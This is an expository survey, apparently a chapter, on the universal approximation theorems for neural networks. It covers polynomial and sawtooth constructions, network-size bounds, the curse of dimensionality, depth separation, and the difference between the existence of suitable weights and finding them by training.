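Every monomial of degree k is a linear combination of kth powers of weighted sums of the inputs. Park and Wojtowytsch derive these formulas by differentiating (h₁x₁ + … + hₙxₙ)ᵏ with respect to h₁, …, hₙ, so differentiation produces products as well as powers. Since networks can approximate every power of a weighted sum, they can approximate every monomial and therefore every polynomial. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, they can then approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded set.

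With softplus, the formula for xy becomes a network of four units:

xy ≈ (1/h²) · [s(h(x + y)) + s(−h(x + y)) − s(h(x − y)) − s(−h(x − y))]

With h = 0.1, the output weights are 100 and −100, and the network returns 0.9983 at x = y = 1. So a one-hidden-layer network can approximate multiplication on a bounded region, although it cannot multiply exactly. The approximation breaks down farther out, and at x = y = 100 the network returns about 1,861 instead of 10,000.

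Leshno and colleagues also determine which directions the input weights must cover. Suppose each unit's weight vector must be a multiple of some vector in a set A, while its bias is free. The networks are then universal exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial (one whose monomials all have the same degree) is zero at every vector in A.

If a network has two inputs and its weight vectors lie only along the axes, the polynomial xy is zero on all of A, so universality fails. Such networks compute only functions of the form f(x) + g(y), which cannot come close to xy. A nonzero homogeneous polynomial in two variables is zero along only finitely many lines through the origin, so with two inputs, universality holds exactly when A contains infinitely many directions.

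### Why each unit needs a constant

The theorem fails if the units have no bias. Leshno and colleagues give the example of the sine function, which is continuous, bounded and not a polynomial. Without biases, a sine network computes

a₁ sin(w₁x) + … + aₘ sin(wₘx)

A network with sine activations and no biases computes an odd function, meaning that its value at −x is minus its value at x. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 0, while cos 0 = 1, so it cannot approximate the cosine with an error below 1 on any interval containing 0. With a bias, one unit computes the cosine exactly, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

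In the derivative argument, the bias moves the unit to a point where the kth derivative is not zero. All the even derivatives of the sine are zero at 0, so zero bias yields only odd powers of x. The exponential function does not need a bias, because exp(wx + θ) = exp(θ) · exp(wx), so a bias only rescales the unit's output, which the output weight can also do.

### Counting the units for a polynomial

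*A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (Chong, 2020) gives an algebraic proof that also shows how many units are enough. The polynomials of degree at most d in n inputs form a space of dimension C(n + d, n), with one dimension for each monomial. If that many units are each close to a polynomial in this space, and none of these polynomials is a weighted sum of the others, then weighted sums of the units approximate every polynomial in the space.

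For one input, Chong shows that such polynomials are easy to find. If p is a polynomial of degree d with no zero coefficients, then p(a₁x), …, p(a_{d+1}x) are independent in this sense exactly when a₁, …, a_{d+1} are all different. For example, p(t) = 1 + t + t² with the numbers 0, 1 and −1 gives 1, 1 + x + x² and 1 − x + x². Half the difference of the last two is x, and subtracting the first from half their sum gives x².

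A smooth activation function is close to a polynomial of degree d near any point, and at a suitable point none of the polynomial's coefficients is zero. Scaling the input weights by a small h keeps every unit's input near that point, and shrinking h improves the accuracy without adding units. For example, the softplus network for x² uses C(3, 1) = 3 units at every tolerance, counting one for the constant.

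Almost any choice of input weights satisfies the independence condition, so we could draw them at random, scale them down and adjust only the output weights. Chong points out that such a result is about what a network can represent, not whether it can learn.

Chong states the count for every continuous σ that is not a polynomial of degree below d, but it cannot hold for ReLU. The count for x² would be 3 units, and by the earlier argument about straight pieces, a network with three ReLU units differs from x² by at least 1/128 somewhere on the unit interval. Chong's introduction also cites a lower bound that rules out a fixed number of ReLU units.

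The gap in the proof seems to be that it approximates σ by polynomials on longer and longer intervals but treats their coefficients as fixed. On the interval from −λ to λ, the quadratic closest to ReLU is t²/(2λ) + t/2 + λ/16. Its leading coefficient shrinks as the interval grows, which cancels the expected gain in accuracy.

### Physical networks that mix the inputs themselves

Some researchers are trying to run neural networks on physical systems, such as beams of light, to save energy. In such a system the engineer often cannot choose the activation function, so a criterion for which ones work has practical value. Savinson, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Universality of physical neural networks with multivariate nonlinearity*, study systems that compute

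f(x) = c₁σ(a₁∘x + b₁) + … + cᵣσ(aᵣ∘x + bᵣ)

Here a∘x only multiplies each input by its own number, so σ has to mix the inputs, and it takes the whole list of them at once. In an ordinary network, the weights mix the inputs and the activation function acts on a single number.

For smooth σ, Savinson and colleagues prove that such systems are universal if and only if no partial derivative of σ of any order is zero everywhere. This condition is stricter than requiring that σ not be a polynomial. For example, σ(x, y) = y·eˣ is not a polynomial, but its second derivative with respect to y is zero everywhere. Every network built from it is a straight line in y, so it cannot approximate y². The function e^(x + y) meets the condition because none of its partial derivatives is ever zero.

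Their proof combines Cybenko's method with the derivative argument. Suppose every network has integral zero against some signed measure. Differentiating these integrals with respect to the scaling factors a and setting a = 0 shows that every monomial also has integral zero. The measure must then be zero, so the networks are dense.

No two parts of a real device respond in exactly the same way, so Savinson and colleagues also treat the case where each term has its own function σⱼ, assuming that each σⱼ has a power series and meets the criterion. They prove this case by induction on the degree of the polynomials.

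For degree 0, they set a = 0 and choose b so that σⱼ(b) is not zero, which gives a constant. Now suppose that the system can approximate every polynomial of degree up to N. They take a term that is not yet in use, scale its input by a small ε and expand σⱼ(εa∘x + b) in powers of the inputs:

- The part of degree up to N is a polynomial that the system can already approximate, so other terms can subtract it.
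- The part of degree N + 1 has size εᴺ⁺¹.
- Everything of higher degree has size at most about εᴺ⁺².

Dividing by εᴺ⁺¹ and letting ε tend to 0 leaves only the part of degree N + 1. This part is a linear combination of all the monomials of that degree, and the next step is to separate them.

With two inputs and degree 2, for example, the mixture contains x², xy and y². If we scale x by δ and y by δ³, these monomials acquire the factors δ², δ⁴ and δ⁶. For small δ, x² dominates, so dividing by δ² isolates it. We can then subtract the x² term and isolate xy in the same way, followed by y². Savinson and colleagues use powers of N + 1 as the exponents of δ. In the step from degree 0 to degree 1, these exponents are all equal, so they don't separate the monomials. Powers of N + 2, as in this example, work in every step.

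The induction for quadratic layers doubles the degree with each layer and computes every monomial exactly. This method keeps the number of layers fixed, raises the degree by one at a time, and approximates at every step by subtracting nearly equal quantities. Noise in a physical device would limit it much as rounding limits the softplus network.

Savinson and colleagues use the criterion to design an optical device. A laser beam passes through a half-reflecting mirror and bounces between the mirror and a scattering surface, crossing a grid of pixels several times. The pixels encode copies of the input. The criterion holds for almost all idealized lossless surfaces, but it fails if the surface does not mix light from different pixels.

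In simulations with images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, the best version correctly classified 98.42% of the MNIST digits and 90.19% of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Accuracy rose with the number of copies of the input until the system began to overfit. The paper describes universality as the ability to learn arbitrary relationships between data, but its theorem shows only that suitable settings exist.

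### Polynomial activations in deeper networks

Quadratic layers are universal if the depth can grow, although the criterion of Leshno and colleagues rules out σ(t) = t² for networks with a single hidden layer. With L hidden layers and a polynomial activation function of degree k, the output is a polynomial of degree at most kᴸ, however wide the layers are. A network with a polynomial activation function is therefore not universal at any fixed depth. Adding layers as the tolerance shrinks removes this limit on the degree.

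Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, prove that networks with n inputs, m outputs and n + m + 2 units in every hidden layer are universal when the number of layers is unlimited. This holds for every continuous activation function whose graph is not a straight line and that has a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point, including every polynomial of degree 2 or more.

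In their construction, each layer has n units that store the inputs, m units that store the outputs computed so far, and remaining units that do the arithmetic. With σ(t) = t², two units multiply two numbers using the formula for xy. To build x₁²x₂x₃, the network computes x₂x₃ in one layer and multiplies by x₁ in each of the next two. It then adds the result to a stored output and starts on the next monomial.

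To keep a number in a register, a unit has to pass it on unchanged, although its activation function is not the identity. This is where the derivative comes in, because a function with a nonzero derivative looks like a sloping straight line close up. For the square, one unit gives

[(1 + hx)² − 1] / (2h) = x + hx²/2

With h = 0.01 the error is at most 0.005 for x between −1 and 1. The errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a deeper network needs a smaller h and larger weights.

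For other polynomial activations σ, the arithmetic unit approximates x² by σ(α + hx) − 2σ(α) + σ(α − hx), divided by h²σ″(α), for small h. This takes two hidden units instead of one. One point α with σ″(α) ≠ 0 is enough, because later layers can multiply again to get higher powers. A network with one hidden layer can't multiply repeatedly, so it needs a nonzero derivative of every order.

For the square itself, Kidger and Lyons save one unit per layer. They compute all outputs but one monomial by monomial, using the register of the remaining output as working space. That last output has no spare register to work in, so they compute it as a single chain of multiplications and additions, which requires dividing by the inputs. The network approximates 1/x, for x between 0 and 2, by the product

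(1 + u)(1 + u²)(1 + u⁴)(1 + u⁸)…, where u = 1 − x

At x = ½, the product of the first four factors is already 1.99997. The paper describes the saving as "paying a heavy price in depth" but does not work out how the depth grows with the accuracy.

Park and Wojtowytsch prove a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds what it computes to its input. Any nonlinear activation function with a power series that converges everywhere works if each layer passes on n + 2 numbers and has at least four units.

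Ismailov (2026), in *Universal Approximation Theorem for Input-Connected Multilayer Perceptrons*, removes the need for a derivative by feeding the original inputs into every layer, so the network does not have to carry them forward through its own units. For these networks, with no limit on depth or width, a continuous activation function works if and only if its graph is not a straight line.

The proof smooths the activation function, takes a second difference to obtain x², and forms products from squares. The functions the networks can approximate therefore form an algebra, and Stone's theorem applies. The smoothing step is simpler than in the one-hidden-layer case because it only has to produce a function that is not a straight line. Some smoothed version must qualify if the activation function is not a straight line, because the activation function is the limit of its smoothed versions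 and a limit of straight lines is a straight line. Straight-line activation functions fail at any depth, because every layer, and so the whole network, computes only weighted sums of the inputs plus constants.

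## How large the network must be

A density theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for every tolerance but doesn't limit its size. No single limit could hold for all continuous functions. Bernstein proved in 1938 that for any sequence of numbers decreasing to zero, some continuous function on an interval has exactly those numbers as the errors of its best polynomial approximations of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If we choose the sequence 1/log₁₀(n + 10), the error starts at 1 and is still above 0.1 at degree nine billion. To estimate a size, we have to assume more about the target function than continuity, usually that it is smooth.

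### The price of every monomial

The construction from quadratic layers can need one unit for each monomial, and there are C(n + m, n) monomials of degree at most m in n variables. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which gives 308,505 monomials of degree at most 2 and 15,943,435,565 of degree at most 4. Storing one four-byte weight per monomial takes 1.2 megabytes for degree 2 and 64 gigabytes for degree 4. A third quadratic layer raises the degree to 8, which gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ monomials.

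So the depth stays very small while the width grows very quickly. Degree 4 is also low for approximating a complicated function, and the degree needed depends on how smooth the function is.

### How fast polynomials converge

To approximate |x| within 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1, a Bernstein polynomial needs a degree of about 6,400, because its largest error, at the corner at x = 0, is about 0.8/√n for degree n. Bernstein showed in 1914 that the best polynomial of degree n has an error of about 0.28/n, so a degree of about 28 is enough. As we saw, two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, although no ReLU network computes x² exactly.

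Smoother functions are easier to approximate with polynomials. In 1911 Dunham Jackson proved that if the sth derivative of a function on an interval is bounded, polynomials of degree n can approximate it with an error of at most a constant times 1/nˢ. The absolute value has a bounded first derivative away from 0, and its rate of 1/n fits the case s = 1. For analytic functions, which agree with a power series near every point, the error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

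### Why monomials are a poor basis

Rates like these measure how close the best polynomial comes, but not whether a computer can evaluate it accurately. On the interval from −1 to 1, high powers of x can be almost the same. For example, x²⁰ and x²² never differ by more than about 0.035, so a sum of monomials needs enormous coefficients of opposite sign to use the difference.

Chebyshev polynomials show how large these coefficients get. They are defined by Tₖ(cos θ) = cos kθ, so T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. Each stays between −1 and 1 on the interval, but T₂₀ written out in monomials has a coefficient of −6,553,600. In single precision, neighbouring numbers of that size are half a unit apart, so near x = 1 rounding error overwhelms a function that never exceeds 1. The same cancellation between large terms limited the softplus network for x².

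The remedy is to use Chebyshev polynomials as building blocks. They are orthogonal: the product of any two different ones averages to zero under a suitable weighting of the interval. We can therefore calculate each coefficient separately, and no coefficient of a function bounded by 1 exceeds 4/π in absolute value. For |x|, stopping the Chebyshev series at an even degree n leaves a maximum error of exactly 2/(π(n + 1)). Degree 64 brings the error below 0.01, which is about twice the lowest degree that any polynomial would need and about a hundredth of the degree that Bernstein's polynomials need.

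Quadratic layers can produce these polynomials as easily as monomials. The identity for a product of cosines becomes

Tⱼ(x)Tₖ(x) = ½Tⱼ₊ₖ(x) + ½T₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎(x) for j ≥ k

and in particular T₂ₖ = 2Tₖ² − 1. Four layers with weights of only 2 and −1 turn x into T₁₆.

Orthogonal polynomials can also approximate functions where power series fail. The power series 1 − x² + x⁴ − … for 1/(1 + x²) fails at x = 1, where its partial sums alternate between 1 and 0 while the function equals ½. The Chebyshev series of the same function, cut off at degree 10, is within 0.00005 of it everywhere on [−1, 1]. With several inputs, though, there are as many products of Chebyshev polynomials as monomials up to any given degree, so changing the basis improves the arithmetic but does not reduce the number of terms.

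### Yarotsky's sawtooth construction

Stacking layers makes polynomials cheap for ReLU networks too. Yarotsky (2016) showed that a deep ReLU network can approximate x² with a number of units that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. The construction starts from the tent function on the unit interval,

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. Feeding the output of g back into g gives g₂(x) = g(g(x)), which has two teeth. Each further step doubles the number, so gₖ is a sawtooth with 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth. Yarotsky's formula is

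x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − g_J(x)/4ᴶ

with an error of at most 1/4ᴶ⁺¹.

There is a short proof that also gives the error exactly, which Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*, use as their starting point. Let F(x) = x − x². For x up to ½, g(x) = 2x, and

¼g(x) + ¼F(g(x)) = x/2 + ¼(2x − 4x²) = x − x² = F(x)

By symmetry the same equation holds on the other half. Now replace the F on the left by the whole expression, again and again. After J steps,

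F(x) = g₁(x)/4 + … + g_J(x)/4ᴶ + F(g_J(x))/4ᴶ

The formula leaves out the last term. Since F lies between 0 and ¼ on the unit interval, the approximation is never below the true value and exceeds it by at most 1/4ᴶ⁺¹.

At x = 0.3, the first three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so the formula gives 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375. Subtracting the remainder, F(0.4)/64 = 0.24/64 = 0.00375, gives 0.09, the exact value of 0.3².

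The approximation consists of straight pieces that meet x² at 2ᴶ + 1 equally spaced points. A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for each piece, and at least 353 units for an error of one millionth. The deep version needs only nine steps for the same error. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, fit each step into a layer of at most five units, for a total of at most 45. For an error of 10⁻¹², the network with one hidden layer needs about 354,000 units, while the deep version needs at most 95.

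A network can approximate products by using a rescaled version of the identity from squaring networks, xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2. When x and y lie between 0 and 1, the rescaling keeps every number to be squared in that range too. If the approximate square is too high by at most δ, the product is off by at most 2δ. With three sawtooth steps, x = 0.6 and y = 0.2 give 0.325 − 0.18125 − 0.021875 = 0.121875, while the true product is 0.12. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) extends the square to negative inputs by replacing x with |x|.

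A monomial of degree D takes D − 1 multiplications. If the network clips each intermediate result to the unit interval, the errors add up to at most 2(D − 1)δ. Each further sawtooth step divides δ by 4, so a higher degree requires few extra steps per multiplication. Computing one product to within a millionth takes ten steps, and computing a monomial of degree 16 to the same accuracy takes twelve steps per product. The size of a deep ReLU network that approximates a polynomial therefore depends mainly on the number of terms.

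### The size for a smooth target

To approximate a general smooth function, Yarotsky uses many polynomials of low degree, each on a small region, rather than polynomials of high degree. Suppose f is defined on the unit cube in d dimensions and its derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in absolute value. The construction has four steps.

1. Divide each side of the cube into N equal parts, which gives (N + 1)ᵈ grid points.
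2. Around each grid point, build a bump that is zero outside a small neighbourhood, so that all the bumps add up to 1 everywhere. Each bump is a product of d one-variable trapezoids, which ReLU units compute exactly.
3. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of f of degree n − 1, which matches f and its derivatives there.
4. Multiply each polynomial by its bump and add up the results, using the approximate multiplication above.

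The Taylor polynomials are off by at most (d/N)ⁿ/n!, so a tolerance of ε requires N to grow like ε^(−1/n). The number of grid points then grows like ε^(−d/n), and each needs a small network whose size depends on ln(1/ε). Yarotsky's theorem states that a network with at most

c · ε^(−d/n) · (ln(1/ε) + 1)

weights and units is enough, where c depends on d and n but not on f.

Let n = 2 and ε = 0.1, and split the tolerance equally between the Taylor step and the multiplications. The condition d²/(2N²) ≤ 0.05 gives N ≥ 3.17d. Each Taylor polynomial has d + 1 terms, so the network must compute (d + 1)(N + 1)ᵈ products.

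| Inputs d | Parts per side N | Products to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 192 |
| 3 | 10 | 5,324 |
| 5 | 16 | 8,519,142 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

For 784 inputs the count has more than 2,600 digits. These figures are smaller than Yarotsky's own, because his formula for N assumes that up to 2ᵈ overlapping errors can add up at each point. The bumps sum to 1, so they only average the errors.

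This growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality, and it also affects other approximation methods. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) list Bernstein polynomials as needing on the order of ε^(−2d) coefficients for d inputs and a tolerance of ε, which is 10²⁰ for ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.1.

### Why no cleverer network avoids it

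Yarotsky also proved a lower bound, by a counting argument. The argument places a grid of Nᵈ bumps in the cube, narrow enough not to overlap. A bump of width about 1/N whose nth derivative is at most 1 can be as tall as a constant times 1/Nⁿ. Each bump can point up or down independently, and all 2^(Nᵈ) resulting functions belong to the class of smooth targets.

Now suppose that one network design can approximate all of them to within half the height of a bump, given the right weights for each. Its output at the centres of the bumps must then be able to take every combination of signs. But a ReLU network with W weights can do this at no more than about W² points, whatever its layout. So W² has to be at least about Nᵈ. With ε proportional to 1/Nⁿ, this gives

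W ≥ c · ε^(−d/(2n))

For ten inputs and n = 2, each tenfold cut in the error multiplies this minimum by 316 and, ignoring logarithmic factors, the size of Yarotsky's construction by 100,000.

Later constructions closed the gap between the exponents d/n and d/(2n). Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, proved that networks with width about N and depth about L, up to logarithmic factors, reach an error of order N^(−2n/d)L^(−2n/d) for functions with n derivatives. If the width stays fixed, the number of weights grows in proportion to L, and the rate matches the lower bound up to logarithms. These networks use bit extraction, which packs many values of the target into the digits of a single weight for later layers to read out. Yarotsky showed that if the weights must vary continuously with the target, the best possible order for the number of weights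 is ε^(−d/n).

The exponents leave out large constants. Jiao and colleagues use a bound of the same type whose error factor grows only polynomially with the number of inputs d, but they point out that the width still contains a factor of 3ᵈ. An example is a function of ten inputs whose values and first derivatives are at most B, and whose first derivatives differ between two points by at most B times the distance between them. At the smallest permitted setting, the layers are about 2.7 billion units wide and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 7,600B. The constant function 0 already has an error of at most B, and the theorem guarantees an error below B only when the product of the width and depth parameters exceeds about five billion.

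The lower bound is a worst-case result, in which one network design that can approximate every function in the class must be large because the class contains functions that wiggle independently in each cell of a fine grid. Yarotsky also constructs a single smooth function for which the required size grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to d/n. Neither result implies that a given target, such as the function that labels photographs, needs a large network.

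### What smoother activation functions and deeper networks change

Yarotsky also proved a lower bound that applies to individual target functions. If the target has continuous second derivatives and is not affine, a ReLU network with h hidden layers needs at least about ε^(−1/(2h)) units to approximate it within ε. This is because the number of units limits how many flat pieces a ReLU network of fixed depth can produce, and a curved target takes more pieces to approximate as ε shrinks.

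Smooth activation functions do not have this limit. We saw that three softplus units approximate x² to any accuracy, but their weights grow without bound as the error shrinks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, prove a general result with some control over the weights. They assume that the activation function has derivatives of every order, is not a polynomial, has a bounded slope and stays close to either ReLU or a step function. The sigmoid and most common smooth activation functions meet these conditions. Networks of depth 6 then reach the rate N^(−s/d) with N weights, measured by root-mean-square error, for every degree of smoothness s. Depth 7 gives the same rate in the other error measure they consider. ReLU networks of any fixed depth cannot reach this rate for every s.

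Liu and colleagues bound the weights by a power of 1/ε. With ten inputs and s = 2, their formula allows weights of order ε⁻³⁵, or 10³⁵ at a tolerance of 0.1, which is near the single-precision limit of about 3 × 10³⁸. The result is again a guarantee for the worst target in the class, and the exponent still depends on d.

Huang and Zhang ask how much further the sawtooth idea can go. They study sums of the form

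α(φ(x) + βφ(φ(x)) + β²φ(φ(φ(x))) + …)

where the same function φ produces every term. In Yarotsky's case, φ is the tent function and β = ¼. They prove that if φ consists of finitely many straight pieces, the only functions with three continuous derivatives that such a sum can equal are polynomials of degree at most 2. For a genuine quadratic, the error after L terms cannot shrink faster than 4⁻ᴸ. The remainder formula shows why. The tent function leaves the point ⅔ where it is, so the leftover term there is always F(⅔) = 2/9, divided by 4ᴸ. This rigidity applies to sums of exactly this form, and ReLU networks in general can approximate polynomials of any degree.

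A φ that drives its input towards zero avoids this problem. Huang and Zhang construct one with φ(x) ≤ x²/α for a constant α > 1, using the activation function √(1 + t²) − 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t. Repeatedly squaring a number between 0 and 1 shrinks it very fast, and the leftover term shrinks with it. After n rounds the error in approximating t² is less than |t| raised to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹. For |t| up to ½, five rounds give an error below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, while five sawtooth steps guarantee only about 0.00024. The weights also stay bounded however small the tolerance, unlike those of the softplus network.

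This speed carries over to polynomials, but with several inputs the number of monomials slows the approximation again. Huang and Zhang consider functions whose power series has absolutely summable coefficients on the cube from −1 to 1. On any smaller cube inside it, a network of depth L and width 4, with links that let later layers reuse earlier outputs, achieves an error of order e^(−cL^(1/d)). To reach an error ε, the depth therefore has to grow like the dth power of ln(1/ε). For an error of 0.001 and ten inputs, with c = 1, this is about 250 million. The depth is still exponential in d, but the base is ln(1/ε), about 7 here, instead of a power of 1/ε.

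The function 1/(1 + x²) falls outside that class because its power series diverges at the ends of the interval. Lai, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, cover it by using networks to approximate Legendre polynomials, another orthogonal family, instead of monomials. Their result applies to any function that is analytic on the closed cube. For these functions, adding depth reduces the error more than adding width. In the most favourable regime, where the width N grows roughly like Lᵈ, the error falls like N^(−CL). They also prove that no ReLU network architecture of width N and depth L can approximate every function in the class with an error below a constant times N^(−2L), so the two bounds have the same form.

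### Targets that need few units

Since the lower bounds come from functions with an independent detail in every cell of a grid, a target that lacks such detail may need far fewer units. Andrew Barron identified one large class in 1993. Write the target as a mixture of waves,

f(x) = the integral of e^(iw·x) f̃(w) over all w

where f̃(w) is the strength of the wave with frequencies w. The Barron norm ‖f‖ is the integral of |w|·|f̃(w)|, the total strength with fast waves counting for more. In the form that Mukherjee and Talukdar give, the theorem says that if all inputs lie within distance r of the origin, a one-hidden-layer network with m + 1 S-shaped units achieves

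average squared error ≤ 4r²‖f‖²/m

for any probability distribution over those inputs. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

A function with a finite Barron norm is, up to scaling, an average of a huge number of S-shaped steps. If we draw m of these steps at random and average them, the typical error falls like 1/√m, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country.

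For example, the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2) has a Barron norm of at most √d. If the input vectors lie in the unit ball, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 takes at most about 400d units, or 313,600 for 784 inputs. The guarantee covers only average error, so the error can still be large in small regions.

The Barron norm can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs d. Let h(t) be sin t + ⅓ sin 3t, divided by its largest value, 0.943. The amplitudes of its two waves add up to √2, although h never exceeds 1. The product h(x₁)h(x₂)…h(x_d) never exceeds 1 either, but the amplitudes of its waves add up to 2^(d/2), and its Barron norm is at least √d times that. With 100 inputs the norm is over 10¹⁶, which makes the theorem's bound too large to be useful. Barron's class avoids the curse of dimensionality because it excludes functions like this one.

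**Functions built from small parts.** Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It consists of seven functions of two variables. Let each map the unit square into the unit interval, with derivatives up to second order of at most 1. In the worst case, the errors in approximating the seven functions add up, so keeping the total error within 0.1 means approximating each to within 0.1/7. By the calculation behind the table, each function then takes 17 parts per side and 972 products, for a total of 6,804 products. A general function of eight inputs takes about 2.5 × 10¹².

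If smoothness and the bound on how fast errors grow are fixed, the required network size depends mainly on the largest number of inputs to any one part of the target function. Only deep networks can achieve this saving, because a single hidden layer cannot compute intermediate results and feed them into another function. The network's connections must also follow the structure of the target, or training must discover that structure.

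**Functions with a short algorithm.** Kratsios and colleagues extend this idea from small parts to computations. They measure how hard a function is by the number of elementary operations (additions, multiplications, roots, maxima and so on) needed to calculate it. They prove that any such calculation with error ε can be converted into a network with error 2ε, whose depth and size follow from those of the calculation.

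They illustrate this with shortest routes. The inputs are the lengths of the roads between k towns, and the outputs are the shortest distances. For ten towns there are 45 inputs, and rates for general functions of comparable regularity give a size of order ε^(−ck²). But a classical algorithm solves the problem by repeating one step: for each town v and each pair of towns i and j, replace the distance between i and j by the smaller of itself and the route through v. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is

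ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b)

so one layer of 90 ReLU units handles all pairs for one town v. Ten layers, 900 units in total, compute every shortest distance exactly. The theorem of Kratsios and colleagues, which covers many other activation functions, gives a number of weights that grows only like ln(1/ε) when k is fixed.

They contrast this with two functions that look equally irregular by the classical measure, √x and a typical path of Brownian motion (the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle). The classical theory predicts about ε⁻² units for both, because its estimate depends only on how abruptly they can change. The new theorem gives about ε⁻¹ for √x, because there is a short way to calculate it.

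The same work shows that a general feedforward model, including one with attention, is universal if and only if it contains some operation whose graph is not flat. The proof assumes that copies of the model can run side by side and that the model is definable, a condition from logic that rules out operations that oscillate forever, like the sine on the whole number line. Ismailov found the same criterion for networks that feed the inputs into every layer. Both results allow unlimited depth.

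Kratsios and colleagues conclude that nearly all architectures share the same baseline approximation power, so architectures should be compared on other properties, such as how well they train. Their estimates of network size can be no better than the known algorithm for computing the target function. Nobody has written down a short calculation that recognises a cat in a photograph, so the theorem gives no size estimate for that task.

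### When depth is indispensable

Shallow networks also need an enormous number of units to approximate some sawtooth functions even roughly. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Matus Telgarsky, 2015) introduced the argument, which counts how often the output of a network of one variable can cross the level ½. The k-fold tent function crosses it 2ᵏ times and needs only two units per step, because composing layers multiplies the number of crossings. Each unit added to a single layer adds only about one crossing.

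Telgarsky strengthened the result in 2016. For every k, he constructed a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average over the unit cube. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units cannot bring the average error below 1/64. The target function depends on only one input, so high dimension does not cause this gap. However, for k = 20 the function is a sawtooth with about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ teeth, which are too narrow for any measurement to tell apart.

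Other separations compare one hidden layer with two. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir gave a target in 2016 for which one hidden layer needs exponentially many units in the number of inputs, but they measured the error with a probability distribution designed for the proof. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, obtain a separation for the most familiar distribution, in which every input is an independent standard normal number. Their target is

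F(x) = sin(4π√d·|x|²)

where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs.

With two hidden layers, the network first approximates each xᵢ² and adds the results, then approximates the sine of the sum. This requires a width of at most order d^(5/2)·(d + ln(1/ε))/ε.

With one hidden layer, each unit depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs, while F depends only on the distance from the origin. Bortolotto and colleagues average each unit over all rotations, which leaves F unchanged. For rapidly oscillating components, this averaging cancels almost all of the unit, and its overlap with F is at most of order 2^(−d/4). Approximating F therefore takes about 2^(d/4) units. For d = 784 inputs, this is about 10⁵⁹, not counting a constant and a polynomial factor in the theorem.

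The theorem assumes that the shallow network's weights stay below a bound of order d + ln(1/ε). It covers sufficiently large even d and compares the networks at small, fixed root-mean-square errors. Bortolotto and colleagues checked all of their theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so the mathematics is secure. It is less clear how much the theorem applies to practical targets, because F oscillates so rapidly. The sum |x|² typically differs from its mean by about √(2d), and over that distance F completes about 2.8d full oscillations, or more than 2,000 for 784 inputs.

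Depth does not always help this much. Mukherjee and Talukdar present a theorem by Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer showing that wide networks whose depth grows only logarithmically and deep networks of fixed width can reach the same accuracy for smooth functions. If M sets the accuracy, the wide network has layers of about Mᵈ units and the deep one has about Mᵈ layers. The deep network uses fewer weights, since fully connecting two layers of Mᵈ units takes M²ᵈ of them. But its width is about 3.3 trillion units for ten inputs and the smoothness in Jiao and colleagues' example above, and the factor Mᵈ appears in the size of both networks.

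## Whether training finds the weights

A sufficiently large network is useful only if someone can find its weights. Hornik and colleagues wrote in 1989 that, since suitable networks exist, any failure in an application must come from "inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. As an example of the last cause, if two patients with identical measurements have different outcomes, no function of the measurements predicts both. "Inadequate learning" covers every cause besides the other two, including too few examples, too little computing time, and a training method that would fail with any realistic amount of either.

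On learning, Hornik and colleagues pointed to White's work on consistency. A procedure is consistent if its estimate converges to the target as the number of examples grows. White proved consistency for networks whose number of units grows at a suitable rate with the number of examples. But consistency sets no limit on computing time, so the estimate may take too long to compute.

### Existence, feasible search and gradient descent

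Nearly everyone trains networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the error on the examples (the loss) would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single weight w with loss (w − 3)², the gradient at w = 0 is −6. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient moves w to 0.6, the next step moves it to 1.08, and later steps approach 3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

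Three claims about a target function are easy to confuse:

- Suitable weights exist.
- Some algorithm finds suitable weights from examples in feasible time.
- Gradient descent from random starting weights finds suitable weights in feasible time.

Universal approximation theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. Sutherland's lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (2025) point out that decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are universal too, although people rarely claim that they can do anything.

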